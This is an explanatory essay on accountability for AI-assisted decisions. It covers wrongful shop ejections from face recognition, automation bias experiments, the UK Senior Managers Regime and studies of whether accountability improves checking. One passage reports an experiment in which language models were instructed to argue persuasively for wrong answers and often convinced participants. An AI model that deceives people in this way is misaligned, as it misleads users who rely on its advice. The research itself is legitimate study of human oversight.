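# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions: one accountable owner or mandatory double verification

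## AI-assisted decisions, automation bias and two ways to assign responsibility

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person formally makes after seeing an AI system's output. Examples include a doctor reading a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it and a shop guard deciding how to respond to a phone alert for a known thief. Some outputs are wrong, and someone has to notice before anyone acts on them. The single-owner model makes one named person answer for the decision, in the hope that this person will check the output more carefully. Double verification forbids any action until two people have each confirmed the output, since one may notice an error the other missed.

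Face recognition in British shops shows the difference. Facewatch, a company that supplies chains such as B&M, Home Bargains and Sports Direct, claims 99.98% accuracy and more than 50,000 alerts, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog essay that draws on a 2022 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, describes the steps behind an alert. A shop employee files an incident report with a photograph. Facewatch turns the photograph into a numerical template and adds it to the watchlists of shops in the area. A camera at the door compares arriving faces with the watchlist, and two algorithms score the likeness one after the other. A human reviewer looks at the matches they pass, and the alert goes to the shop. Someone there has to compare the customer with the alert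 on the phone and decide whether to walk over.

Under single ownership of the decision, the duty manager might be the person responsible. She may ask the guard what he thinks, but she has to answer for the decision if the customer turns out to be innocent. The UK's Senior Managers Regime applies the same idea to much more senior staff at financial firms. Under double verification, the manager and the guard each compare the customer with the photograph, and they approach the customer only if both say yes. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a similar rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database.

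How much either arrangement helps depends on where the mistake occurs. Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London made Warren Rajah leave, although he was not on any watchlist. The alert concerned someone else, and the retailer blamed "human error", according to *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* (Donaldson, 2026). Three employees stood in front of Rajah, but only one compared his face with the phone, according to SmarterArticles, and her nod to the others decided the matter. A second, separate comparison might well have prevented his removal.

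A second face check would not have helped Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old whom a Home Bargains in Chester ejected in February 2026. Someone had wrongly connected him with a theft, according to Donaldson's *Pensioner kicked out of shop* (2026), so the face on the record was presumably his own and a second reviewer would have confirmed the match. The vendor's accuracy figure can miss the same kind of error. If 99.98% is the share of alerts that are right, 50,000 alerts should include about ten wrong ones. Yet Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports that in a single year the campaign group was in contact with 21 innocent people whom shops had wrongly flagged. The two numbers do not measure the same thing, since a correct match to a false accusation can count as accurate.

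### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking it against other available information. Much of the early research came from aviation. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two errors that the bias can produce. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the guard misses a known thief because the phone showed no alert. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation although other information contradicts it or a check was possible, as when the guard ejects a wrongly flagged customer without properly comparing him with the photograph.

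Double verification can only work against commission errors, because it starts from an output. When the system produces no alert, two people have nothing to confirm. A single owner can, at least in principle, also answer for what the system missed.

Automation bias can occur without AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the UK Post Office case, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also doubt that a breach would be easy to prove, because for many decisions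 nobody can establish what the right, unbiased outcome would have been.

A laboratory experiment avoids that difficulty because the experimenter knows the right answer. Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka warned them that the aid could err and told them that the map and gauges were always correct. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

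Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the instruments. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six. But the aided group did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group.

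That lead came from the 88 events where the aid worked properly, on which aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and unaided students 71.85, a difference of about eleven. Aided students scored a little over two lower on the unprompted events and almost four lower on the misleading ones, which left them about five ahead overall. Removing the aid would therefore have made these students worse at the task, so the result does not support doing without automation. But the lead would have almost vanished if the aid had made twice as many misleading recommendations and students had followed them at the same rate. The tally also treats every event as equal, although ejecting an innocent person from a shop is more serious than missing a gauge.

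The aided students relied on the aid even though they estimated its reliability at only about 81% on average, when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed afterwards that it had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and around 0.6 for commission errors. These correlations come from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in after the session, so they can't show that handing over responsibility caused the errors. Students who had put little effort into the task may simply have described themselves accurately.

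Automation bias also occurs with newer technology than that of the 1990s. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser, which in most conditions was a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). The experimenters told the model which answer to argue for, so some participants had an adviser that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

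Feedback did not help everyone. In one of the experiments, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about from the start, and 61% still sided with a model that had just been wrong four times in a row, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. These rates probably overstate everyday reliance on wrong answers, because an ordinary assistant is not instructed to defend a falsehood as persuasively as it can. The finding about feedback carries over more easily, which is a problem for the shop because a guard who sends an innocent customer away learns of the mistake only if the customer complains and somebody passes the complaint on.

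Training does not remove the problem either. In one trial, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberately planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice did not.

### What "accountable" can mean

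According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Accountability is the one an organisation can change by decree, but the word has several meanings. It can mean having to do the check, or having to explain the decision afterwards to the customer, a superior or a regulator. It can also mean bearing the penalty, whether that is a fine, dismissal or damages.

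In Rajah's case, these were split between different parties. A member of staff did the check. Sainsbury's and Facewatch gave the explanations, and both blamed store staff. Rajah sent Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to establish that he was on no list. The penalty amounted to a £75 voucher from Sainsbury's. Clayton rang the number on the Facewatch poster and reached a recording that told him to send an email. *'Shaking from head to toe'*, an October 2026 TechRadar feature on people in the same position, describes "a dizzying lack of clarity about who is to blame".

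Only checking catches a wrong output. Explanations and penalties come after the customer has left the shop, so they can prevent an error only by changing how people behave beforehand. The case for the single-owner model therefore depends on the psychological claim that people check more carefully when they expect to have to explain themselves or be penalised for a mistake. Double verification doesn't need this claim to get the checking done, because it requires the checking directly. However, it doesn't settle who must explain an error or who faces the penalty, so two employees can each confirm the output in good faith and still leave the customer with nobody to turn to.

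### Owning the system, owning the decision

"One accountable person" can also mean either the owner of the system or the owner of a particular decision. The system's owner is accountable for the choice to use it and for how it runs, including how closely two faces must match to trigger an alert and who may add a face to the watchlist. The decision's owner is accountable for a specific action, such as approaching a particular customer.

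The system owner and the decision owner can prevent different errors. According to SmarterArticles, Sainsbury's is extending Facewatch from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas 2026, which is too many for an executive to look at every alert. An executive can, however, require a police report before anyone goes on the watchlist, or have somebody count the mistakes. The duty manager can stop a particular error, but she does not control the settings, and she probably handles too few alerts to notice that one camera or one colleague's incident reports keep producing bad ones. Naming only a system owner may leave nobody who feels responsible for the customer at the door, while naming only decision owners leaves nobody accountable for a bad watchlist.

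The EU AI Act makes a related division of responsibility between organisations. The provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it and must enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division does not match the causes of the bias. The duty concerning awareness falls on the provider alone, but the bias arises from the motivation of the person checking and the organisation around them as well as from the system's design, and the provider controls neither the motivation nor the organisation.

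Checks also differ in order. In most face recognition work, a human reviews only what the algorithm has already passed. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, call this arrangement sequential and contrast it with pooled judgement, where human and algorithm decide in parallel and someone combines the results. Their experiment measured how much a sequential reviewer can contribute. They picked pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had scored as very similar, mixed in some genuine matches, and showed all the pairs to 801 untrained reviewers without revealing any algorithm's conclusion.

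Reviewers wrongly accepted less than 10% of the false matches that only a loose setting would let through, but more than 20% of those that would also pass a strict setting. They recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs. A stricter setting therefore produces fewer false alarms, but the remaining ones are more likely to fool reviewers. The photographs were frontal and evenly lit, and no alert had primed the reviewers to expect a match. A guard comparing a CCTV still with a moving customer would most likely do worse.

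Order also matters when there are two human reviewers. A second reviewer who knows the first's verdict may just be agreeing with a colleague, as happened with the two employees who took a nod as proof against Rajah. The second review is an independent check if neither reviewer knows the other's conclusion. A stricter version also hides the AI output until each reviewer has judged the case. A shop could run the independent check with two phones and a rule against conferring, but hiding the output is much harder there, because without the alert nobody would be looking at that customer.

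## How a rule of one accountable person works

The UK's Senior Managers Regime lets a bank decide how many people check an AI output before anyone acts on it, but settles in advance which executives must answer if those checks prove inadequate. The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance of failures or by pointing to collective decisions. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a substantial shift towards individual accountability, but adds that accountability follows from assigned responsibility "in theory at least".

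The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most British financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

### From a written responsibility to a penalty

A firm first divides the key areas of its business among its senior managers and applies for regulatory approval of each manager. Every manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, a formal document that specifies what he or she is accountable for, according to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 report on AI in consumer finance. If a manager's statement lists consumer lending, she cannot easily claim later that she thought someone else was responsible for it.

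The regulators can then act against her on either of two grounds, according to an article on AI and the regime by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. One is the duty of responsibility, which requires her to take the steps reasonably expected of her to prevent or stop regulatory breaches in her area. The other is a code of conduct, which requires her, among other things, to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is under effective control and complies with the rules.

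To establish that a manager failed in her duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove three things under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000: that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. In 2013 Parliament legislated to make senior bankers prove that their steps were reasonable, but it dropped this provision before it took effect. The burden of proof matters more with AI than with older systems because, if nobody can reconstruct why a model went wrong or what a manager could have known about it, the side that bears the burden is likely to lose.

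A manager who loses may face public censure, an unlimited fine, suspension or a ban from the industry. FCA rules forbid her firm to pay the fine and forbid insurance against it. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail also commits a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, if her conduct fell far below the reasonable standard.

An ordinary IT failure at the bank TSB in 2018 gives some idea of what this means in practice. TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the platform. He failed partly because he accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without enough evidence.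 A manager who accepts a vendor's accuracy figures for an AI system in the same way would be in a similar position.

### An AI credit decision at a bank

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve loans. Loan officers read each recommendation and make the formal decision. The system overestimates what people with irregular incomes can repay, the officers follow its recommendations, and some customers end up with debts they cannot afford.

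Several senior managers could have to answer for this. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations function, which normally looks after technology, and the chief risk function, which manages the firm's risk controls. But a senior manager in charge of credit applications is responsible for how they turn out, whatever tools her staff use, and Addleshaw Goddard thinks she is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in IT or risk. The best-known example of a rule of one accountable person therefore makes one person accountable for each area of the business, and an AI system can span several areas.

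These executives are system owners, and probably none of them has seen the applications. The loan officer who owns each decision also has conduct rules to follow, but the regime puts its main pressure on the executives.

To penalise the head of lending, the regulator would need a breach by the bank and evidence that her own conduct fell short. One unaffordable loan would not be enough. Addleshaw Goddard infers from past IT cases that reasonable steps probably include considering what the tool is for and what it depends on, looking carefully at how staff tested and approved it, and monitoring how it performs in use.

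Saying that a human made each decision would not help her much. *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the law firm TLT's advice to clients, warns that having a person "in the loop" will not be enough. The bank should document what it expects that person to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how they record and escalate a challenge. TLT names credit as one of the areas where firms should do this now.

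These records are the part of the regime that comes closest to addressing automation bias. If loan officers accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, the model may be excellent, or the officers may have stopped reading the files. A log of their challenges, together with later repayment data, would help show which. A head of lending who had never asked for either would have trouble showing that she took reasonable steps. But the regime does not specify what rate of agreement is too high, and officers can fill a log with routine entries without really checking the recommendations.

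### Why blame should produce safer systems

The regime is meant to work by deterrence. An executive who expects to take the blame for a failure has a reason to pay for testing, to limit what the system may do and to switch it off when it goes wrong. Fines already give her firm some reason to do this, but shareholders bear most of the cost, and executives may consider the fines worth paying. The Mills Review suggests that in a technological arms race personal accountability could restrain firms from pursuing "growth at all costs" and from treating sanctions as "a priced risk".

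A calculation with invented figures shows how the incentive works. A manager believes that her credit system has a 10% chance of causing a serious breach this year, and that if it does, the regulator has a one-in-five chance of successfully pursuing her. A fine and a damaged career would cost her the equivalent of £500,000, so her expected loss is £10,000 (0.10 × 0.20 × £500,000). Extra testing would cut the chance of a breach to 4%. If she were liable regardless of the steps she had taken, the testing would reduce her expected loss to £4,000. If reasonable steps were a defence, it might reduce the loss to almost nothing, because she would be protected even if a properly tested system failed. The bank pays for the testing, so a fairly small personal risk may be enough to make her ask for it.

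In the same example, if the regulator pursues only one case in fifty, the expected loss without testing falls to £1,000, so the manager has less incentive to test. Her incentive also depends on what the regulator accepts as reasonable. She benefits from any step the regulator accepts, whether or not it reduces errors, so she may prefer collecting many sign-offs to running a test that might delay the launch.

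Deterrence can also go too far. An accountable manager shares the blame for a bad system but gets little of the benefit that a good one brings to customers, so she may reject a tool that would make fewer mistakes than her staff. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the House of Commons Treasury Committee heard that unclear standards and worry about personal liability may be holding back AI in some areas.

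The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives an example in which the standard is hard to apply. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, although advisers have told her that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases and that nobody can fully remove the risk. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that she is not "personally culpable" but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

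With 10,000 customers, that would mean 500 people seriously harmed and possibly no senior manager at fault, because the test is of the manager's conduct, and the outcome matters only for establishing that the firm broke a rule. However, the duty also covers breaches that continue. Approving the tool may have been reasonable on the evidence from the pilot, but leaving it on after complaints from the 5% began to arrive would be much harder to defend. The manager therefore has good reason to find out about failures quickly, unless she thinks she will be safer not knowing. The requirement to monitor is meant to prevent her from protecting herself that way.

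### Applying the regime to AI

Britain has no AI-specific rules for financial firms, so this accountability rests on general standards. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised the regulators and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and concluded that they were "not doing enough" about the risks. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance senior managers need before they can answer for harm that AI causes. Witnesses had told the committee that some tools were so opaque that senior managers struggled to assess the risks to consumers.

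The FCA had meanwhile asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to review the longer-term effects of AI on consumer finance. The Mills Review sorts uses of AI into five levels of autonomy and assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each level.

| Level and human role | Division of work | The review's finding on the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | Works effectively |
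| 2. Collaborator | Human and AI work together | Works effectively |
| 3. Consultant | AI recommends, the human decides | Works effectively, but the human may have to challenge outputs |
| 4. Approver | AI prepares, the human authorises | Accountability stays clear, oversight gets harder |
| 5. Observer | AI acts within limits, the human monitors | Accountability is harder to exercise, and real human control is hard to demonstrate |

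The loan officer in the example is formally at level three. But deciding on a recommendation differs from authorising a prepared decision mainly in how much thought the officer gives it. An officer who relies on the system may drift to level four without any change in the software or the job description. The review's reassurance about the first three levels therefore depends on officers continuing to challenge the output, which automation bias makes less likely.

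At levels four and five the review is less certain. Its summary table has accountability remaining clear, while its text warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for an outcome, or that those responsible may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". Both can be true. The Statement of Responsibilities will still contain a name, but the person named may have had little influence on what the system did, particularly if the model's behaviour drifted after she approved it. (Blame without control is one of the main objections to single ownership.)

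The review suggests that future models may be less opaque, which could ease the problem. It also suggests that better tools for testing systems before and after launch could help managers take reasonable steps, including for models that an outside company supplies. It reports demand for clearer guidance on what those steps are.

Kirk, Toms and colleagues report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that nobody who responded to the review, which drew on 140 written submissions, wanted to change the accountability model. This agreement is evidence that firms find the regime acceptable, but it does not show that the regime reduces errors. Firms also had a commercial interest in guidance since, according to the review, clarity should give them more confidence to adopt autonomous systems.

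The FCA and PRA told the Treasury Committee that they saw no need for a new senior role for AI. Kirk and colleagues report that Mills later did not recommend one either. A dedicated AI executive would give outsiders an obvious person to question, and might understand the technology better than a head of lending does. But the head of lending, who knows the borrowers and controls the staff who act on the model's recommendations, could then treat the model as someone else's responsibility. Leaving responsibility with the business areas avoids this, but managers must then answer for technology they may not understand.

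The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), came out in October and collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contact with firms and its own testing programmes. Its three main areas are governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and the ability to withstand disruption, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The guidance also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). The warning is consistent with the TSB case, in which a senior manager remained answerable for a system that a supplier ran.

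Examples suit a standard that depends on circumstances, but managers must still work out how their own cases compare. *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that some members of the industry body TheCityUK favoured illustrative scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings did little to clarify what regulators expect. If he is right, the Treasury Committee's question about senior managers is still largely unanswered.

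Managers may get an answer through enforcement instead. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. This forecast comes from people who sell legal advice. Still, managers would probably learn more about reasonable steps from a few published decisions than from another set of examples. In November the FCA also addressed agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

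The government and the regulators aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. One proposal would shorten the statutory deadline for approving a senior manager to two months. Faster approval need not weaken deterrence, which depends mainly on what happens to managers after something goes wrong.

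### An owner paired with a validator

Banking regulators want mathematical models to have independent reviewers as well as an accountable owner. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that made a model's owner accountable for how the model performed and how the bank used it. Validation was to come mainly from people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The regulators called this work "effective challenge" and asked banks to ensure that the reviewers had enough expertise and standing to force changes.

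Pairing the accountable owner with an independent validator addresses a weakness in the argument that fear of blame makes owners careful. An owner may also want the model to succeed because her targets or bonus depend on it, which makes her a poor judge of her own tests. A validator with no stake in the launch can look for faults more freely. If the owner ignores the validator's written warning, she will find it harder to claim that she took reasonable steps.

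British banks work under a similar arrangement. Under the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, the board should appoint an accountable individual to establish a sound framework for managing model risk, and the bank should have independent validators who challenge how staff develop and use each model. Whoever approves a model must make sure that somebody acts on the validators' recommendations. The bank writes responsibility for the framework into a senior manager's Statement of Responsibilities. The regulators consider that these principles already apply to AI, according to a briefing by Addleshaw Goddard. When the PRA finalised the principles in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), it clarified that a bank may appoint more than one accountable senior manager.

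A validator provides a second check, but of the model rather than of each decision. In the loan example, a validator might test the system on thousands of past applications and discover that it misjudges people with irregular incomes. Two loan officers who each confirmed a single recommendation would be less likely to see that pattern. But they could catch a mistake that affects only one applicant, such as a misread payslip, which a validator working with totals would not see.

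### The case for a single owner

*Artificial Intelligence on Trial* (2025), a paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes extending ownership well beyond finance by giving every system an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner". It defines this owner as the person or role with final accountability for what the system does. The owner need not have built or deployed the system, but must have formal authority to approve and oversee it. An organisation would name the owner before using the system.

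The argument begins with what political theorists call the problem of many hands. A developer may have no say over when a system goes live, while a compliance officer can see a risk without being liable for it. Each can do a narrow job correctly and still leave a fault for which nobody is responsible. The proposed owner would be responsible for design, deployment and operation and would bear the liability, so that the person who takes the blame also has the power to stop the system. Proponents say the rule also helps regulators and injured customers, who can find out whom to ask without first working out how the organisation is structured.

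The paper applies this to a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding it discriminated against women. The tool had learned from the CVs of mostly male applicants and marked down CVs containing the word "women". According to the paper, Amazon treated the tool as an experiment, and responsibility for it was spread across engineers, human resources staff and executives. Under the proposal, the head of human resources would have signed off fairness audits and kept a register of the tool's risks to diversity.

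Such an audit might well have exposed the fault sooner. But the example cannot show that naming an owner would have produced a good audit, because the paper does not compare Amazon with a similar company that had a named owner. Its three case studies, which also cover finance and healthcare, rely on published accounts, and the paper calls for interviews and fieldwork to validate the idea.

The proposal would also require more of one person than the Senior Managers Regime does. British regulators let several executives answer for the same AI system, each within a separate area, and so accept some of the overlap that the proposal is meant to remove. Having a single owner would prevent arguments about whose fault a bad loan was. But the owner would need to understand the model, the lending business and the law well enough to know when to intervene, and in a large bank, to do so for many systems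 at once.

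## Does accountability make people check AI more carefully?

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) counted 266 experiments on accountability up to 2016, with subjects ranging from auditors to young footballers, but few of these experiments involve a machine that gives advice. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, and missed at least one other.

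### Students, pilots and an automated aid

In the better known of those two, from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with a fallible automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable. Those accountable for something else, such as their speed, showed no such benefit.

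The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people have to answer for. A loan officer who must explain every Friday why her queue is so long is accountable for speed, which gives her a reason to check less.

Telling people to check does not seem to be enough either. In another experiment, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's recommendations and others that they must. Students who could verify followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong recommendations, and those who had to verify followed 3.31, which was not a significant difference. Displaying the word "Verify" with each recommendation had no effect. Teaching students about commission errors (following wrong recommendations) and omission errors (missing events the aid did not flag) reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors.

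*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel studies in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

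This second finding is a correlation from a post hoc analysis. The researchers controlled which pilots received the accountability instructions, but not which pilots felt accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. A pilot who has just verified a warning also has good reason to describe herself as accountable, so the checking could instead cause the reported feeling. The finding therefore doesn't establish that an airline could reduce errors by making its pilots feel more accountable, and the researchers' accountability instructions did not reduce errors.

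Perhaps the attempt failed because airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so having to account to a researcher added little. If so, accountability might still help a shop guard who has never had to explain a decision. It would be less likely to help doctors or bankers, who already work under professional rules.

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been present. This is a problem for any rule that relies on people explaining themselves afterwards, because a loan officer, for example, can sincerely describe evidence that was never there. A record of which files she opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of checking than her recollection.

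The second study Wilkins found was Shah and Bliss's (2017) *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake in real combat can mean firing on one's own side. Their automated aid was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The accountable students may have learned to stop following the aid when it was wrong. But if the students were split evenly across the four conditions, each had only 13 people, and a real difference can easily go undetected in groups that small.

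Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is nearby. In earlier studies, the researcher had posed as an authority figure and stayed for the experiment, but a manager or regulator is rarely in the room. Forty students, split evenly into two groups, played a 16-minute game in which they assigned doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients in one hospital while a computer agent ran another. They could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back to a similar extent. The accountable group read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other group heard that a broken hard drive had prevented data collection, and the drive lay unplugged beside the computer.

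| Average per student | Accountable | Not accountable | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 | Yes |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 | Yes |
| Patients the student treated | 79.6 | 82.6 | Yes |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 | No |

Expecting an interview evidently changed what the students did, but it did not clearly improve the joint result. Sharing may simply be easier to defend to an interviewer than keeping everyone for oneself. The accountable students reported no more effort and felt no better prepared to justify their decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether accountability makes people check AI more carefully, because the agent gave no advice and the students had no wrong output to catch.

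### Accountability and AI advice

Accountability can also make people rely on an algorithm more. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked people to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a small business loan application. An outsider would review the application, so the second group was under more pressure to justify the figure. Everyone made a first estimate, received another from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and then gave a final figure.

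The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. If someone starts at $300,000, hears $340,000 and settles on $330,000, the weight is 30,000/40,000, or 0.75. When people did not know how accurate the adviser was, they gave the algorithm more weight for the loan application than for the decision to sell. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human by a wider margin than people whose goal was to be accurate.

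An algorithm's figure looks impartial, so it is easy to defend to someone else. A loan officer has the same reason to follow her system, because if the loan fails, agreeing with the system will probably be easier to explain than overruling it. Aghazadeh and colleagues also found that knowing the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate generally increased reliance, but the increase was smaller for the algorithm on the loan application. People who expected scrutiny may have paid more attention to the algorithm's imperfection, which could counteract the incentive to follow it.

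The result is a reason not to assume that people under pressure to justify themselves will challenge the algorithm. But it is not direct evidence of more mistakes, since giving more weight to an algorithm is sensible if the algorithm is good. Selling a house also differs from applying for a loan in more than accountability.

Rewarding people may work better than making them explain themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of people's over-reliance on AI to badly aligned incentives in the usual design of AI-assisted decisions. In its experiment, new incentive mechanisms significantly reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. This supports the idea that consequences affect how carefully people check, although a reward for good decisions differs from a possible penalty years later.

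Effort also affects whether people correct AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. An organisation that wants more corrections could therefore make them easier before it makes anyone more accountable. If a bank lets loan officers accept a recommendation with one click but requires a page of reasons to reject it, the bank is discouraging the corrections that accountability is meant to encourage.

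Direct evidence on accountability and current AI is scarce. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited. An ongoing experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, addresses the question more directly. Participants forecast demand for a product, with or without an AI tool, while researchers separately vary participants' trust in the tool and their accountability for its errors. The experiment started in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

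### When accountability improves judgement

These mixed results fit what psychologists had already found about accountability between people. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to Wilkins' summary, the benefits were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. Tetlock added in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that people must respect the audience and must not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done. He also said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

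The timing matters because someone who learns of the interview only after deciding can do little except defend the decision. The audience's views matter because a person who knows them can save effort by agreeing. If she doesn't know them, she has to consider what different critics might object to, and may then notice that the AI output is wrong.

*The social context of accountability* reports an experiment in which some participants knew their audience's view. The 191 participants rated an interviewer's performance, and half heard that a supervisor had already rated it negatively. Accountable participants who knew this gave harsher ratings, and their ratings were less accurate in overall level. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that accountable managers may likewise favour information acceptable to the people they answer to over the most accurate information. In an advertising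 agency, the research department's supervisors may expect numbers while the creative department's expect empathy, so accountability can pull two managers in opposite directions on the same question.

In the shop, a guard has a reason to accept the alert if he knows his manager wants more thieves stopped, and a reason to ignore it if he knows his manager hates complaints. Knowing what the manager wants doesn't help him judge whether the customer's face matches the photograph.

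### Process and outcome

Process accountability requires people to justify how they decided, while outcome accountability requires them to answer for how the decision turned out. The manager could ask the guard which features he compared and how long he looked, or she could ask only whether the customer proved to be the thief. If most alerts are correct, a guard who barely looks will often be right, so a good outcome doesn't show that he checked carefully.

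Laboratory experiments mostly favour holding people accountable for how they decide (process accountability) over holding them accountable for the results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which process accountability led people to search for more information, judge probabilities better and hold on less to failing investments. Psychologists have offered two explanations. One is that outcome accountability may cause so much stress that thinking becomes rigid, while people who answer for the process know a defensible method will protect them. The other is that process accountability directs attention to how to decide well, whereas a demand for accuracy gives no guidance on how to achieve it.

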